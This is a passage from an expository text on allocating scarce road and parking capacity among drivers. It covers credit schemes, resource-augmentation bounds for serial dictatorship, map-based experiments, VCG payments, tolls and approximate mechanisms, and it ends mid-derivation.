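Taking turns still doesn't account for how urgent each driver's trip is on a given day. Suppose the bridge saves either of two drivers ten minutes, and each driver independently has an urgent trip on one day in five, when each minute counts as five. If they take turns, the driver without the bridge loses an average of 18 weighted minutes a day. Giving the bridge to an urgent driver whenever there is one reduces the loss to 11.6.

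Credits that nobody can buy or sell are a way to get closer to that figure. Ezzat Elokda, Andrea Censi, Saverio Bolognani and co-workers have developed *karma* schemes, in which people bid credits for priority and the credits that winners spend go back to the participants. Claiming urgency uses up credits, so someone who gives way today can bid more on a day that matters to her.

Bidding honestly is at best an equilibrium, because the value of a saved credit depends on what others will bid later. Suppose Ann has one credit, an ordinary trip today and an urgent trip tomorrow, and a coin toss settles ties. If Ben will bid two credits tomorrow, her credit will be worthless then, so she should spend it today. If he won't bid, she should save it. No bid is best in both cases. Hoffmann and colleagues add that the auction minimizes total travel time only if its parameters suit the population, which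 could be hard to arrange, and that the assignment stays random even when everyone's trips are equally urgent.

Mauro Salazar and co-workers use an artificial currency with set prices instead of bids. Drivers pay credits to use the fast route and earn them on the slow one. In the example with three drivers, the fast route could cost one credit and the slow route could earn two. One slow day then pays for exactly two fast days, so everyone takes the slow route one day in three, as in the rotation, but each driver chooses her own day. Her best choice still depends on how many others choose the same day, so this too leads to an equilibrium and gives no driver a dominant strategy.

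The prices fix the average split between the routes, but not the split on a particular day. If 3,000 drivers choose their slow days independently, about 2,000 take the fast route each day, and the number rarely differs from that by more than about 50. On a morning when a storm makes every trip urgent, far more than 2,000 drivers will want the fast route, and the planner needs a random draw or a higher price for that day.

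## Extra capacity and tests on city maps

Lotteries, turns and credits ration a fixed number of places, but a planner can also add places. Suppose every road has room for two cars in each direction instead of one, and the four drivers going to the stadium are taken in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Driver 1 still goes to J2 to save a metre, but driver 2 can now use the short road there too, and drivers 3 and 4 keep their own roads. The total is 1,002 metres, compared with 14,974 metres for the same order with single places.

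*Resource augmentation* measures this by multiplying every capacity by a factor g, running the strategyproof rule on the larger network, and dividing the rule's social cost by the lowest possible social cost on the original network. The largest ratio over all cases is the rule's approximation ratio with capacity factor g. The ratio can fall below 1, as it does here (1,002/1,003), because the two costs come from different networks.

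Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, traces the idea to a 1985 result by Sleator and Tarjan about computer caches, which are small, fast memories that hold only k pages of data. A program that cannot foresee which pages it will need may have to fetch k times as many as one that can, so larger caches look worse by this measure. But if the program with foresight has only about half as much cache, the standard method, which has no foresight, fetches at most twice as many pages. Caragiannis and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply this kind of comparison to strategyproof rules.

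### Exact bounds for facilities

Their theorems concern the assignment of n people to facilities such as parking places. The worst-case ratio of serial dictatorship is

- 2ⁿ − 1 with the original capacities,
- log₂(n + 1) with doubled capacities,
- g/(g − 2) with capacities multiplied by a whole number g of 3 or more.

The last bound does not depend on the number of people. The second column of the table gives the bound for n = 1,000, and the third gives the ratio in an example by Caragiannis and colleagues with at most 1,000 people.

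| Capacity factor g | Upper bound | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 2 | 9.97 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

No city could come near the example in the first row, where the longest trip is 2⁹⁹⁹ times as long as the shortest. The other rows describe cases that could exist. In the case for g = 2, parking garages stand along a straight road at positions 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 places. Eight drivers start at position 1, four at 2, two at 4 and one at 8. In the best assignment, the eight drivers from position 1 park at 0 and the other seven park where they start, for a total distance of 8.

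Now double the capacities, let the drivers choose from left to right, and move the first garage slightly to the left so that it loses every tie. The first eight drivers fill the garage at 2, which now has eight places. The four drivers who start at 2 fill the garage at 4, the next two fill the one at 8, and the last driver goes to 16. The total is 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 32, which is log₂(15 + 1) = 4 times the minimum.

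Each step of this displacement involves half as many people travelling twice as far, so every step adds the same total distance. If the number of people instead shrinks by a factor of g while the distance each travels doubles, each step adds 2/g times as much total distance as the one before. With g = 1 the added distance doubles at each step and the loss is exponential. With g = 3 it shrinks, and 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … adds up to 3.

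The extra places have to grow in proportion to the original capacity. One more place on the right road repairs the stadium chain, but Caragiannis and colleagues note that adding a fixed number of places to each facility doesn't improve the worst case much. Suppose the groups on the straight road have 10, 9, 8, … and 1 drivers, each group has a garage of the same size, and the planner adds one place to every garage. Ten drivers then fill the garage that had nine places, nine fill the next, and so on for ten steps. The total for the 55 drivers is 2,036, against a minimum of 10.

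### How the proof works

The proof splits each facility into single places, each of which can hold g people after the expansion. It then draws one arrow per person, from her place in the best assignment to her place under serial dictatorship. At most one arrow leaves each place and at most g arrive. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the worst cases are trees, in which the arrows start at places that never fill up and lead to a single root, with exactly g arrows entering each place in between.

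For g = 1 the tree is a single chain. Take three people who choose in the order 1, 2, 3. Write pᵢ for person i's cost in the best assignment and zᵢ for her cost under serial dictatorship. Person 1 could have had her place in the best assignment, so z₁ ≤ p₁. Person 2 finds person 1 in her place but can detour to the place that person 1 gave up, and person 3 can detour by way of both. This gives

- z₁ ≤ p₁
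- z₂ ≤ p₂ + z₁ + p₁
- z₃ ≤ p₃ + z₂ + p₂ + z₁ + p₁

Finding the largest z₁ + z₂ + z₃ that these inequalities allow is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, which here amounts to looking for weights that combine the inequalities into a bound on the sum. The weights 4, 2 and 1 give

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ 7p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃ ≤ 7(p₁ + p₂ + p₃),

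and 7 is 2³ − 1. Each inequality corresponds to a path in the tree from an unfilled place to one person's arrow, so Caragiannis and colleagues call a valid set of weights a *path covering*. The bound is the largest total weight that passes through any one arrow. For g of 3 or more, they use weights that shrink by a factor of g with each extra step, and every arrow then carries the same total, g/(g − 2).

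Arndt, Ascher and Pruhs (2023), in *Resource Augmentation Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Online Transportation Problem*, prove the same bound with a shorter argument about cars and parking garages. With capacity factor g, a driver who finds her place full has g other drivers ahead of her and can detour by way of each. The lowest-cost detour costs at most the average. A detour runs back along the other driver's trip and on to a free place, and each stretch costs at most that driver's own bound. The first driver's bound is therefore her cost in the best assignment plus 2/g times the sum of the other drivers' bounds. Each driver's cost p then counts once in her own bound, 2/g times in the bound of the driver she displaced, (2/g)² times in the next, and so on. These multiples of p add up to at most g/(g − 2).

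### Whether the comparison is fair

Caragiannis and colleagues argue that comparing a truthful rule with an unrestricted optimum is unfair unless the rule is given some advantage to compensate. This is a weak argument, because the ordinary ratio measures how much worse the outcome is on the city's existing network when the rule must be truthful, which a planner wants to know.

Roughgarden gives a more practical reason. A planner can work out how much capacity the best assignment would need to perform acceptably, which is easier than analysing the rule and the capacity together, and then build g times as much. Extra computer memory is often cheap, but extra road capacity is not. Arndt and colleagues concede that the best objection to their result is probably that tripling the capacity is a lot.

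The bounds also give guarantees for a network that nobody expands. Suppose a town's garages have 900 places. By the bound for g = 3, the total under serial dictatorship is at most three times the lowest possible total if each garage had a third of its places. If shrinking the garages that much would raise the lowest possible total by only 20%, then serial dictatorship's total is at most 3.6 times the minimum with the actual garages. Arndt and colleagues accordingly interpret their theorem as a guarantee for lightly loaded systems. Once more than 300 drivers want to park, though, the smaller garages can't hold everyone, so the argument gives no bound at rush hour, when the choice of rule matters most.

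On roads that slow down with traffic, extra capacity can remove the need for a planner to assign routes. Roughgarden presents a theorem he proved with Éva Tardos in 2002 for roads whose delay is 1/(u − x), where u is capacity and x is traffic. If a city doubles the capacity of every road and lets drivers choose their own routes, their total delay is no more than under the best assignment on the original roads.

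Still, doubling capacity improves the worst case far more than randomizing the order. Charikar and colleagues showed that without extra capacity, a random order can have a ratio almost proportional to n. With doubled capacity, the ratio for 1,000 people is at most 10 under any fixed order, and therefore also under a random one. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether a random order does better than that once there is extra capacity.

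With doubled garage capacity alone, another assignment rule stays within a constant factor of the optimum. It treats garages that are more than half full as if they were further away by a constant factor, which steers drivers elsewhere early. Arndt and colleagues cite this result from Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs. The rule isn't strategyproof, because a driver sent past a garage that is more than half full could get a place there by reporting the garage as her location.

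### Why the theorems do not carry over to routes

Nobody has proved these bounds for routes, and on one-way roads they are false. In the earlier example, the bridge has one place, and the ring roads cost 3.1 to Ann's home and 1,000 to Ben's. Suppose g drivers live at Ann's address and choose before Ben. If the planner multiplies every capacity by g, all g drivers cross the bridge to save 0.1 each, which fills it and leaves Ben with his ring road. With the original capacities, the g drivers could have taken their ring road and left the bridge to Ben, whose trip would have cost 2. Ben's ring road can be arbitrarily long, so no capacity factor guarantees any ratio.

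The facility theorems avoid this because a person who finds her facility full can always detour to a place that someone else gave up. The same argument works on a road network if the only places that can fill up are at the end of a trip and two-way streets with ample room connect everything else. Parking meets these conditions. They don't hold in a city where many routes cross a few full bridges and tunnels, so the case for extra capacity there has to rest on experiments.

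### The experiments on Rome and New York

Serafino and colleagues tested fixed and random orders on three road maps. Rome99 covers a large part of Rome in 1999. The other two come from a New York map with 264,346 junctions. The researchers kept the first 4,000 junctions in the file for one and the first 10,000 for the other, then added roads to replace connections through the omitted junctions.

| | Rome99 | NY-4000 | NY-10000 |
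| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junctions | 3,353 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| One-way roads | 8,870 | 10,027 | 312,594 |
| Average number of roads leaving a junction | 2.6 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Average road capacity | 27.3 | 20.5 | 30 |
| Drivers (a third of the junctions) | about 1,100 | about 1,300 | about 3,300 |

They drew each driver's origin and destination independently, with every junction equally likely. They chose the number of drivers by trial, so that drivers would compete for popular roads but everyone could still get a route. For capacity factors from 1 to 2, they then plotted the total distance in kilometres under the best assignment, the fixed order and the random order, along with the ratios of the two priority rules.

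The text describes the results but gives no ratios. Both rules did far better than their worst-case bounds and performed almost identically. The ratios fell steadily as capacity grew on Rome99 and NY-4000, but on NY-10000 they fell markedly only from a capacity factor of 1.8. Serafino and colleagues conclude that the cases behind the worst-case bounds rarely occur in practice.

The experiments support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to, partly because the roads were lightly used. On a square grid the size of Rome99, a trip between two random junctions is about 39 blocks long. With trips of that length, 1,100 drivers would put an average of about five cars on each road, and the average road had room for 27. Most drivers could then take their shortest route under any rule, so a ratio close to 1 would not be surprising. Roads in NY-10000 were even emptier. The average road there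 would carry less than one car even if every trip used 90 roads.

Random trips also spread the traffic out. The worst cases for priority rules need many people heading the same way at once, like the four drivers going to the stadium, and commuters do that every morning. But randomness alone doesn't guarantee a small loss. Arndt and colleagues cite an average-case result for drivers and parking places scattered uniformly at random in a circle, with one place per driver. If each driver takes the nearest free place, the result bounds the expected total at 2.3√n times the expected minimum, or about 73 times for 1,000 drivers.

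The fixed and random orders gave matching results because of how the experiment was designed. If all trips come from the same distribution and the fixed order does not depend on them, the two rules have exactly the same expected cost. The experiment therefore could not detect a harmful fixed order. Such an order could easily arise in a real city, for example if a planner ranks drivers by registration date and a new suburb joins last, so that everyone there chooses after everyone else.

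### Capacities, benchmarks and the second New York map

The map files were made for testing shortest-path programs and list road lengths but no capacities, and Serafino and colleagues do not explain where their starting capacities come from. Their way of adding capacity also differs from the one in the theorems. They multiply the average capacity of the roads leaving a junction and spread the increase evenly among those roads. If an avenue with room for 50 cars and a side street with room for 10 leave the same junction, a factor of 2 adds 30 places to each. The side street then has four times its old capacity, and the avenue 1.6 times. (The printed formula does not contain the factor at all, which must be a slip.)

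Serafino and colleagues compare the priority rules with the best assignment on the original roads, so the benchmark stays the same while the rules get more capacity. The falling ratios therefore show that extra capacity shortens trips, which would be true of almost any rule, but not that the priority rules come closer to the best assignment on roads with the same added capacity. Serafino and colleagues also do not describe how they found the best assignment for more than a thousand drivers, which is a hard problem in general. If they used an approximate method, the true ratios are higher than the plotted ones.

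NY-10000 barely resembles a street map, because on average 31 roads leave each junction. The added connections are the likely cause, since linking about 540 junctions at the edge of the area directly to one another would account for nearly all of the surplus roads. Each added road has its own capacity, although many of them stand for routes that share the same streets in New York. A piece can be cut out of the map without this effect. TU Delft (2011) published 180 pieces of the same New York data, grown outward from random points. The largest has 4,882 junctions, and none has more than 8,108 roads.

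### Rules that the experiments left out

The experiments covered only the two priority rules. They did not include an order based on known origins or trading between drivers who hold claims to places, so they cannot show whether another strategyproof rule would have done better on the same maps.

In theory, rules that need not be truthful could do better. *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences* (Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2023) gives a simple deterministic rule for planners who know only how each person ranks the available places by distance. Without extra capacity, the rule's worst-case ratio grows no faster than n². *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (2026) cites a result by Anshelevich and Zhu that a planner who also knows the distances between the facilities can guarantee a ratio of 3. Road planners know those distances from maps.

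Lack of information therefore explains little of the exponential loss, which no deterministic rule that is truthful and Pareto optimal can avoid. A city that cannot triple its road capacity and wants a better guarantee for a fixed order has to relax another constraint, most obviously the ban on payments.

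## Charging each driver for the cost imposed on others

VCG payments charge each driver the extra cost that her presence causes the others, so the planner can use the assignment with the lowest total cost without giving any driver a reason to lie.

To compute a driver's payment, the planner has to know what the others' trips would have cost without her. Write OPT(D) for the lowest possible total route cost under the reports D, and OPT(D₋ᵢ) for the lowest total if driver i stayed at home. If M(D) is the cheapest assignment, driver i pays

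pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ w(Mⱼ(D)) − OPT(D₋ᵢ).

The sum is the total cost of the others' routes when she is on the road. If she left, the others could keep those routes, so OPT(D₋ᵢ) is at most the sum and the payment is never negative.

Suppose Dora is going to D and Gus is going to G, again with K = 2. The assignment with the lowest total cost gives the scarce road AF to Gus. His trip costs 3 with or without Dora, so she pays nothing. Without Gus, Dora could have used AF, and her trip would have cost 3 instead of 4, so he pays 1.

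If Dora reports F to get AF, her trip to D still costs only 3, but she now has to pay the 2 she adds to Gus's trip.

| Dora's report | Dora's trip | Dora's payment | Dora's total | Gus's trip | Gus's payment | Gus's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D (true) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| F (false) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Without payments this lie saved her 1. With them it costs her 1.

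### Why no lie can pay

An honest driver's route cost plus her payment equals OPT(D) − OPT(D₋ᵢ), the amount her trip adds to the lowest possible total cost for all drivers.

Suppose she lies instead, the planner returns the assignment S′, and she then takes whichever route Q suits her best. Her total cost is

w(Q) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ w(S′ⱼ) − OPT(D₋ᵢ).

Q belongs to her reaction set, so it leads to her true destination and uses only roads on which the others' routes leave a free place. Q and the others' routes in S′ therefore form a feasible assignment for her true destination and the others' reports. This assignment has total cost at least OPT(D), where D now contains her true destination, so her total cost is at least OPT(D) − OPT(D₋ᵢ). The same argument applies to a driver who reports truthfully and then leaves her assigned route.

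The planner must charge Dora for the route it assigns her, even if she drives a different one. If she could cancel the payment of 2 by showing that she never went to F, she would again gain by lying.

### What the payments buy

The approximation ratio is 1 on every network, whereas Serafino and colleagues showed that no deterministic rule without money can guarantee a ratio below 3. The ratio of 1 holds without assuming that there are detours with plenty of room. The planner also finds a route for everyone whenever that is possible. In the ring network where neither order of priority let both Hal and Ida get through, the planner sends each of them on a trip of cost 11. Either driver alone would have had a trip of cost 3, so each adds 8 to the other's cost and is billed 8.

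Hal and Ida therefore each bear a total of 19, of which the planner collects 8. The social cost leaves out payments, on the view that the money is still available for other uses, but payments matter a good deal to the drivers. When Ann and Ben compete for the bridge, Ben gets it, travels at cost 2 and pays 2, while Ann travels at cost 5. Together they bear 9, compared with an expected 8 if the planner tosses a coin for the bridge and charges nothing. The assignment with the lowest social cost therefore leaves the two of them worse off as a group unless the planner returns the money.

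Returning the revenue to drivers can give them a reason to lie. Suppose the planner splits it equally. Ben's payment equals the amount Ann appears to lose without the bridge, and Ann gets half of that payment. If she reports a destination for which her loss would be 3.5 instead of 2, Ben still gets the bridge, because he would lose 4 without it, but he pays 3.5. Ann collects 1.75 instead of 1 and drives home by her ring road as before. A refund avoids this problem only if its size does not depend on the recipient's own report. *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (Csáji and Csercsik, 2026) cites a result by Moulin and Shenker that no rule can be efficient, truthful, voluntary and exactly budget-balanced at the same time.

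If a driver has a route that costs her r and has room for everyone, adding her to the network raises the lowest total cost by at most r, so the cost of her trip plus her payment never exceeds r. The same holds if she may stay at home, with r as the cost of missing the trip. *Socioeconomic Impact of Emerging Mobility Markets and Implementation Strategies* (2020) lists the guarantee that nobody loses by taking part among the standard properties of VCG payments.

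### What the payments require

The proof adds route costs to payments, so both must be in the same unit. Suppose the planner charges one euro per unit of route cost, but Dora is in a hurry and would pay three euros to save one unit. If she tells the truth, her trip costs her 12 euros. If she reports F, it costs her 9 euros plus a payment of 2, so lying saves her a euro.

The planner can fix this by asking every driver for a value of time as well as a destination, and minimising the sum of vᵢ · w(Pᵢ), where vᵢ is the reported value. The same proof still holds. Dora now gets AF by telling the truth, because losing it would cost her 3 euros and Gus only 2. If she is in no hurry but claims to be, she gets AF but pays 2 euros to save time worth only 1 euro to her.

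Papadopoulos, Kordonis and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Pareto-Improving Pricing-and-Routing Schemes for Near-Optimum Freight Routing*, point out that without the right payments many drivers would declare a high value of time to get the fastest route. They design a scheme for trucks on roads that slow down with traffic. Each driver declares an origin and a destination and picks a value of time from a list, and the prices depend on the value picked. Drivers have an incentive to pick the true value, and each expects to do at least as well as if everyone chose their own routes. The scheme avoids the impossibility result by balancing the budget only on average and giving up the exact optimum. Its guarantee of truthfulness applies to the value of time, so a driver might still gain by declaring a false destination.

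The planner also has to solve the assignment problem once with all the drivers and once more for each driver, with that driver left out. For the 1,100 drivers on the map of Rome, that is 1,101 problems. Each solution must be exact because the proof compares the outcome of every lie with the true minimum.

A driver cannot know her bill in advance, because it depends on what the others report. Gus pays 1 if Dora is going to D and nothing if she stays home. He also has to trust the planner, which could raise his bill by inventing a driver who wants AF almost as much as he does.

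Groups can manipulate the payments too. Suppose Lena's route crosses a bridge and a tunnel, each with room for one car. Max needs only the bridge and Nora only the tunnel. Lena's ring road costs 10 more than her direct route, and Max's and Nora's ring roads cost 3 more. The cheapest assignment gives Lena both crossings, and she pays 6. Now let Max and Nora each name a place just past their own crossing that is 10 further by the ring road. The planner gives them the crossings, and neither pays anything:

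- Without Max, the planner could give Lena both crossings, but Nora would then lose 10.
- With Max, Nora keeps the tunnel and Lena loses 10.
- The others lose 10 either way, so Max's payment is 0, and the same reasoning applies to Nora.

Each of them saves 3 at Lena's expense. No group can do this under serial dictatorship.

If Max and Nora really were going to those places, the planner would be giving away two crossings that Lena would have paid up to 10 for. Such an outcome lies outside the *core*, because the planner and Lena could both do better by dealing only with each other. Csáji and Csercsik study when this happens in auctions of gas pipeline capacity. VCG payments always lie in the core if every buyer can draw on every source at the same posted price, but may not if access to the sources differs between buyers. They propose prices derived from the scarcity of each pipe instead.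 The outcome is then always in the core, but telling the truth is no longer a dominant strategy.

### When a toll on each road is enough

A toll is simpler than a VCG payment, which is calculated separately for each driver. Every driver who uses the road pays the same toll and can see it before choosing a route. A toll on AF between 1 and 2 produces the lowest-cost assignment for Dora and Gus. At 1.5, Gus pays the toll to avoid a detour of 2, while Dora takes her detour of 1. The lowest toll that works is 1, which is Gus's VCG payment. At that toll Dora is indifferent, so the planner has to assign her the other route.

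The two coincide whenever all drivers start from one place and value distance equally. To see why, give every junction v a number π(v), the cost of getting there from the origin, tolls included, with π = 0 at the origin itself. A list of such numbers supports the cheapest assignment if every road from u to v satisfies two conditions:

- If the road has a place left, π(v) is at most π(u) + w.
- If the road is in use, π(v) is at least π(u) + w, and any excess is its toll.

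These conditions limit only the differences between the numbers at junctions. If two lists satisfy them, so does the list that takes the smaller number at each junction, so one list is lowest everywhere. Its number for a driver's destination can be found by following the conditions back to the origin, against the direction of roads in use and along roads with places left. These steps give the lowest-cost way to remove that driver and reroute the rest, so the number is OPT(D) − OPT(D₋ᵢ). The lowest tolls therefore charge every driver her VCG payment. If the planner recomputes the tolls from the reports and bills each driver for her assigned route, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy.

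With several origins, there may be no tolls that work. Suppose three one-way roads of length 1 form a ring, X → Y → Z → X, each with room for one car. One driver goes from X to Z, another from Y to X and another from Z to Y. Each can take two ring roads or a direct road of length 12 with plenty of room. Any two of the ring routes share a road, so only one driver can use the ring, and the lowest total length is 2 + 12 + 12 = 26.

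Suppose the driver from X gets the ring. The road from Z to X stays empty, so its toll should be zero, since a positive toll on a road with spare room would only keep drivers off it. The toll on Y → Z must then be at least 10 to keep the driver from Y off the ring, and the toll on X → Y must be at least 10 to keep the driver from Z off it. But the driver from X would then pay at least 20 to save 10, and so would leave the ring too. This problem doesn't arise with VCG payments, because the driver from X pays 10 and the others pay nothing.

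*Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (Harks, 2019) gives the general condition. Prices that are the same for everyone can bring about a given pattern of road use exactly when the cost-minimising problem has no *duality gap*. For drivers choosing among a finite number of routes, this means that the planner could not lower the total by splitting drivers into fractions. On the ring, the planner could lower the total to 3 × (1 + 6) = 21 by sending half of each driver round the ring and half along the direct road. Harks also notes that suitable tolls exist for networks where everyone starts from a single source, even if roads slow down with traffic.

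Fractional route assignments cause no problem when each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. In *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) model travellers as a continuum. Travellers value destinations differently and choose both a destination and a route. Roads may slow down as traffic increases and may also have hard capacities. Under standard conditions on the delays, charging travellers on each road for the delay they cause, plus a charge for scarce capacity, makes the best traffic pattern an equilibrium.

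### Drivers who value time differently

Tolls can differ from VCG payments when drivers' values of time are private, even if all drivers make the same trip. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) first considers parallel roads, where each route is a single road. Suppose a bridge takes 10 minutes, a tunnel 15 and a ring road 25, and the bridge and tunnel have room for one driver each. Three drivers value a minute at 3, 2 and 1 euros. The total cost of their time is lowest when the drivers who value time more get the faster roads.

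The driver on the bridge pushes the next driver into the tunnel and the last one onto the ring road. The next driver loses 5 minutes, valued at 2 euros a minute, and the last loses 10 minutes, valued at 1 euro a minute, so the VCG payment for the bridge is 20 euros. By the same reasoning, it is 10 euros for the tunnel and nothing for the ring road. Jalota and colleagues prove that on parallel roads everyone on the same road has the same VCG payment, and that these payments work as tolls.

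Their counterexample has two drivers and two roads with room for only one car each, one leaving the origin and the other entering the destination. The fastest route uses both roads, so if either driver takes it, the other has no route. Each remaining route uses only one of these roads. As an illustration, suppose the fastest route takes 10 minutes, the route using the road into the destination takes 12, and the route using the road out of the origin takes 15. One driver values a minute at 3 euros and the other at 1 euro. The cheapest assignment gives the first driver the 12-minute route and the second the 15-minute route.

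| | Hurried driver | Patient driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| VCG payment | 5 euros | 6 euros |
| Lowest tolls that work | 9 euros | 6 euros |

The patient driver pays more for the slower route because she keeps the hurried driver, whose time is worth more, from saving two minutes. If the planner used the VCG payments as tolls, she would switch to the 12-minute route, which would cost her 17 euros in time and toll instead of 21. To prevent that, the planner has to raise the toll on the final road to 9 euros.

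This higher toll gives the hurried driver a reason to lie. If he claims to value a minute at 1.50 euros and the planner sets the lowest tolls that fit the reports, he keeps the 12-minute route and pays 6 euros instead of 9. So on this network the planner cannot have both truthful reports and a single price for each road.

The planner can also set tolls without asking drivers for information. Jalota and colleagues start with all tolls at zero and adjust them after each day, raising a road's toll in proportion to the number of cars above its capacity and lowering it in proportion to its unused capacity. If each day's trips come from the same distribution, the total excess traffic and the total extra cost relative to a planner who knows every trip both grow no faster than √T over T days. Their daily averages therefore shrink towards zero, although roads may be over capacity while the tolls settle.

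### Prices when drivers share cars

The same conflict between networks and prices appears when travellers can split a toll by sharing a car. Amin, Jaillet and Wu (2021), in *Efficient Carpooling and Toll Pricing for Autonomous Transportation*, study riders who all make the same trip in self-driving cars. A later version, Amin, Jaillet and colleagues (2023), in *Market Design for Capacity Sharing in Networks*, extends the results to any group that shares a unit of road capacity. A market equilibrium consists of trips, payments and road prices with four properties:

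- Nobody would rather stay at home.
- No group could do better by arranging another trip at the current prices.
- The payments in each car cover the prices of its roads.
- Only full roads have a price.

Any such equilibrium maximises the total value of the trips, but whether one exists depends on the network. In an example from the 2021 paper, three riders each value the trip at 7 and lose 1 per minute of travel, and a car holds two of them. An upper and a lower route take 4 minutes each. A link with no travel time leads from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one, so a car can take the first road of the upper route, the link, and the last road of the lower route and arrive in 2 minutes. Every road except the link has room for one car. In the best arrangement, two riders share a car on the 2-minute route, for a total value of 10, and the third stays at home.

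No prices support this. Let a be the price of the first road on the fast route and b the price of the last. The two riders in the car keep 10 − a − b between them. The rider at home could offer either of them a shared car on the upper route, which is worth 6 − a to the pair. Both riders in the car will refuse only if each already keeps at least 6 − a. Then 10 − a − b ≥ 12 − 2a, so a ≥ b + 2. The same argument for the lower route gives b ≥ a + 2, and the two inequalities cannot both hold.

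This layout, two routes with a link between their middles, is called a Wheatstone network, and the two-driver counterexample of Jalota and colleagues also has it. A network with one origin and one destination is *series-parallel* if it can be built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side, which is possible exactly when no Wheatstone network is embedded in it. Amin and colleagues prove that equilibrium prices exist on every series-parallel network if all riders dislike sharing to the same degree, even if they value the trip and their time differently. If riders differ in how much they dislike sharing, equilibrium prices may not exist even with two parallel roads.

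The layout matters because, on a series-parallel network, the planner can fill the shortest route to capacity, then the shortest remaining route, and so on. The resulting places are the best possible whatever the riders' preferences, so the planner then only has to decide who gets which place. On a Wheatstone network this method can fail at the first step, because the shortest route may use up the limited capacity of roads that two other routes need.

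Under the same two conditions, Amin and colleagues prove that one of the equilibria charges every rider her VCG payment. If a platform collects riders' reports and implements this equilibrium, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Of all the equilibria, this one is also the best for every rider and collects the least in road prices. If each car carries one person, the theorem extends the result for parallel roads to all series-parallel networks.

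In this model, riders report how much they value the trip, their time and having a car to themselves. The platform already knows their shared origin and destination, so the theorem does not cover riders who lie about where they are going. For riders with different trips, or on networks that are not series-parallel, Amin and colleagues restore equilibrium by pricing whole routes, setting separate prices for each group of riders, or both. Two cars may then pay different amounts for the same stretch of road. With several groups, the planner also has to divide the road capacity among them first, which is NP-hard even on a series-parallel network.

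## Payments when the best assignment is too hard to compute

VCG payments require the exact minimum total cost. When all drivers leave from one depot, the cheapest assignment is a minimum-cost flow, which the planner can compute quickly. With many origins and destinations, no fast method is known, and on one-way roads it is NP-complete even to decide whether two drivers can both reach their destinations without exceeding road capacities.

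The best assignment is hard to compute because drivers cannot be split between routes. If they could, the planner would only have to solve a linear program, which computers do quickly even at large sizes. *On the Multi-Commodity Flow with convex objective function* (2026) describes a way to find whole routes by starting from the solution with splitting. The planner picks a driver whose trip is divided in that solution and separates the problem into cases that bar her from some of the roads she was using. The planner then solves each case in the same way.

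For the three drivers who compete for one ring of roads, the version that lets drivers be split among routes has a total of 21. The total rises to 26 whether the planner bars the first driver from the ring or sends her round it, so the planner needs to check only these two cases. In larger problems, the number of cases can double with each divided driver, and the planner has to repeat the whole search to compute each driver's VCG payment.

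### Why an almost optimal assignment rewards lying

The planner could instead use a quick method that usually finds a good assignment, and charge payments by the same formula. Suppose Lena needs both the bridge and the tunnel, Max only the bridge and Nora only the tunnel, and each crossing has room for one car. Taking the direct route instead of the ring road saves Lena 19, Max 10 and Nora 8. The planner ranks drivers by savings per crossing and gives each driver the crossings they need if those are still free. Max ranks first with 10, followed by Lena with 9.5 and Nora with 8. Max and Nora get the crossings and save 18 together, although Lena alone would have saved 19.

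Without Max, this method would have given Lena both crossings, and the others would have saved 19 in total instead of 8. Max therefore pays 11 for a crossing that saves him 10. If he names a place for which the bridge saves only 9, he drops behind Lena, takes his ring road and pays nothing, which leaves him 1 better off. Lena can also gain by naming a place for which the crossings save 21, because she then gets both, actually saves 19 and pays 18. The numbers come from an auction example in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*.

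Each lie gains the driver exactly 1, the amount by which the total cost of the planner's assignment exceeds that of the best one. Nisan and Ronen (2011) explain why in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. Under the VCG formula, a driver's route cost plus her payment equals the total cost of all trips, with her own trip at its true cost and the others' as reported, minus an amount she cannot influence. She therefore wants the total to be as low as possible, and if the planner's method doesn't find the lowest total, she may be able to reduce it by lying.

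A driver therefore cannot gain more by lying, even about their destination, than the gap between the planner's total and the true minimum. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) derives a similar bound for auctions. This bound is weak for a city. If 1,100 drivers travel 10 km each and the planner comes within 0.1% of the minimum, the gap can be 11 km, which is more than one driver's whole trip.

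Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, tested such payments in simulations of three aircraft sharing a landing corridor. In each of 70 random cases, one aircraft overstated its costs a hundredfold. On average, lying benefited that aircraft without payments and hurt it with them, though in some cases it still benefited with payments. Computing the plan and the payments took 147 seconds for three aircraft and 924 seconds for five.

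Nisan and Ronen suggest letting each person submit an appeal along with a truthful report. An appeal proposes different inputs for the planner's method. The planner tries these inputs, judges the results by the original reports and keeps the best. For example, Max could report his real destination and ask the planner to try the calculation with a saving of 9. A driver has no reason to tell any lie she can think of, since she can submit it as an appeal instead. This is a weaker guarantee than making truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

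### Choosing the best from a fixed list

The planner can restore the full guarantee by optimising exactly over fewer assignments. A rule is *maximal-in-range* if it always picks the best assignment from a list S that does not depend on the reports. Write Cᵢ(A) for driver i's true cost under assignment A, and Rⱼ(A) for driver j's cost according to his report. The planner picks the assignment A* in S with the lowest total reported cost and charges driver i

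pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ(A*) − min over B in S of Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ(B).

Her cost and payment together are

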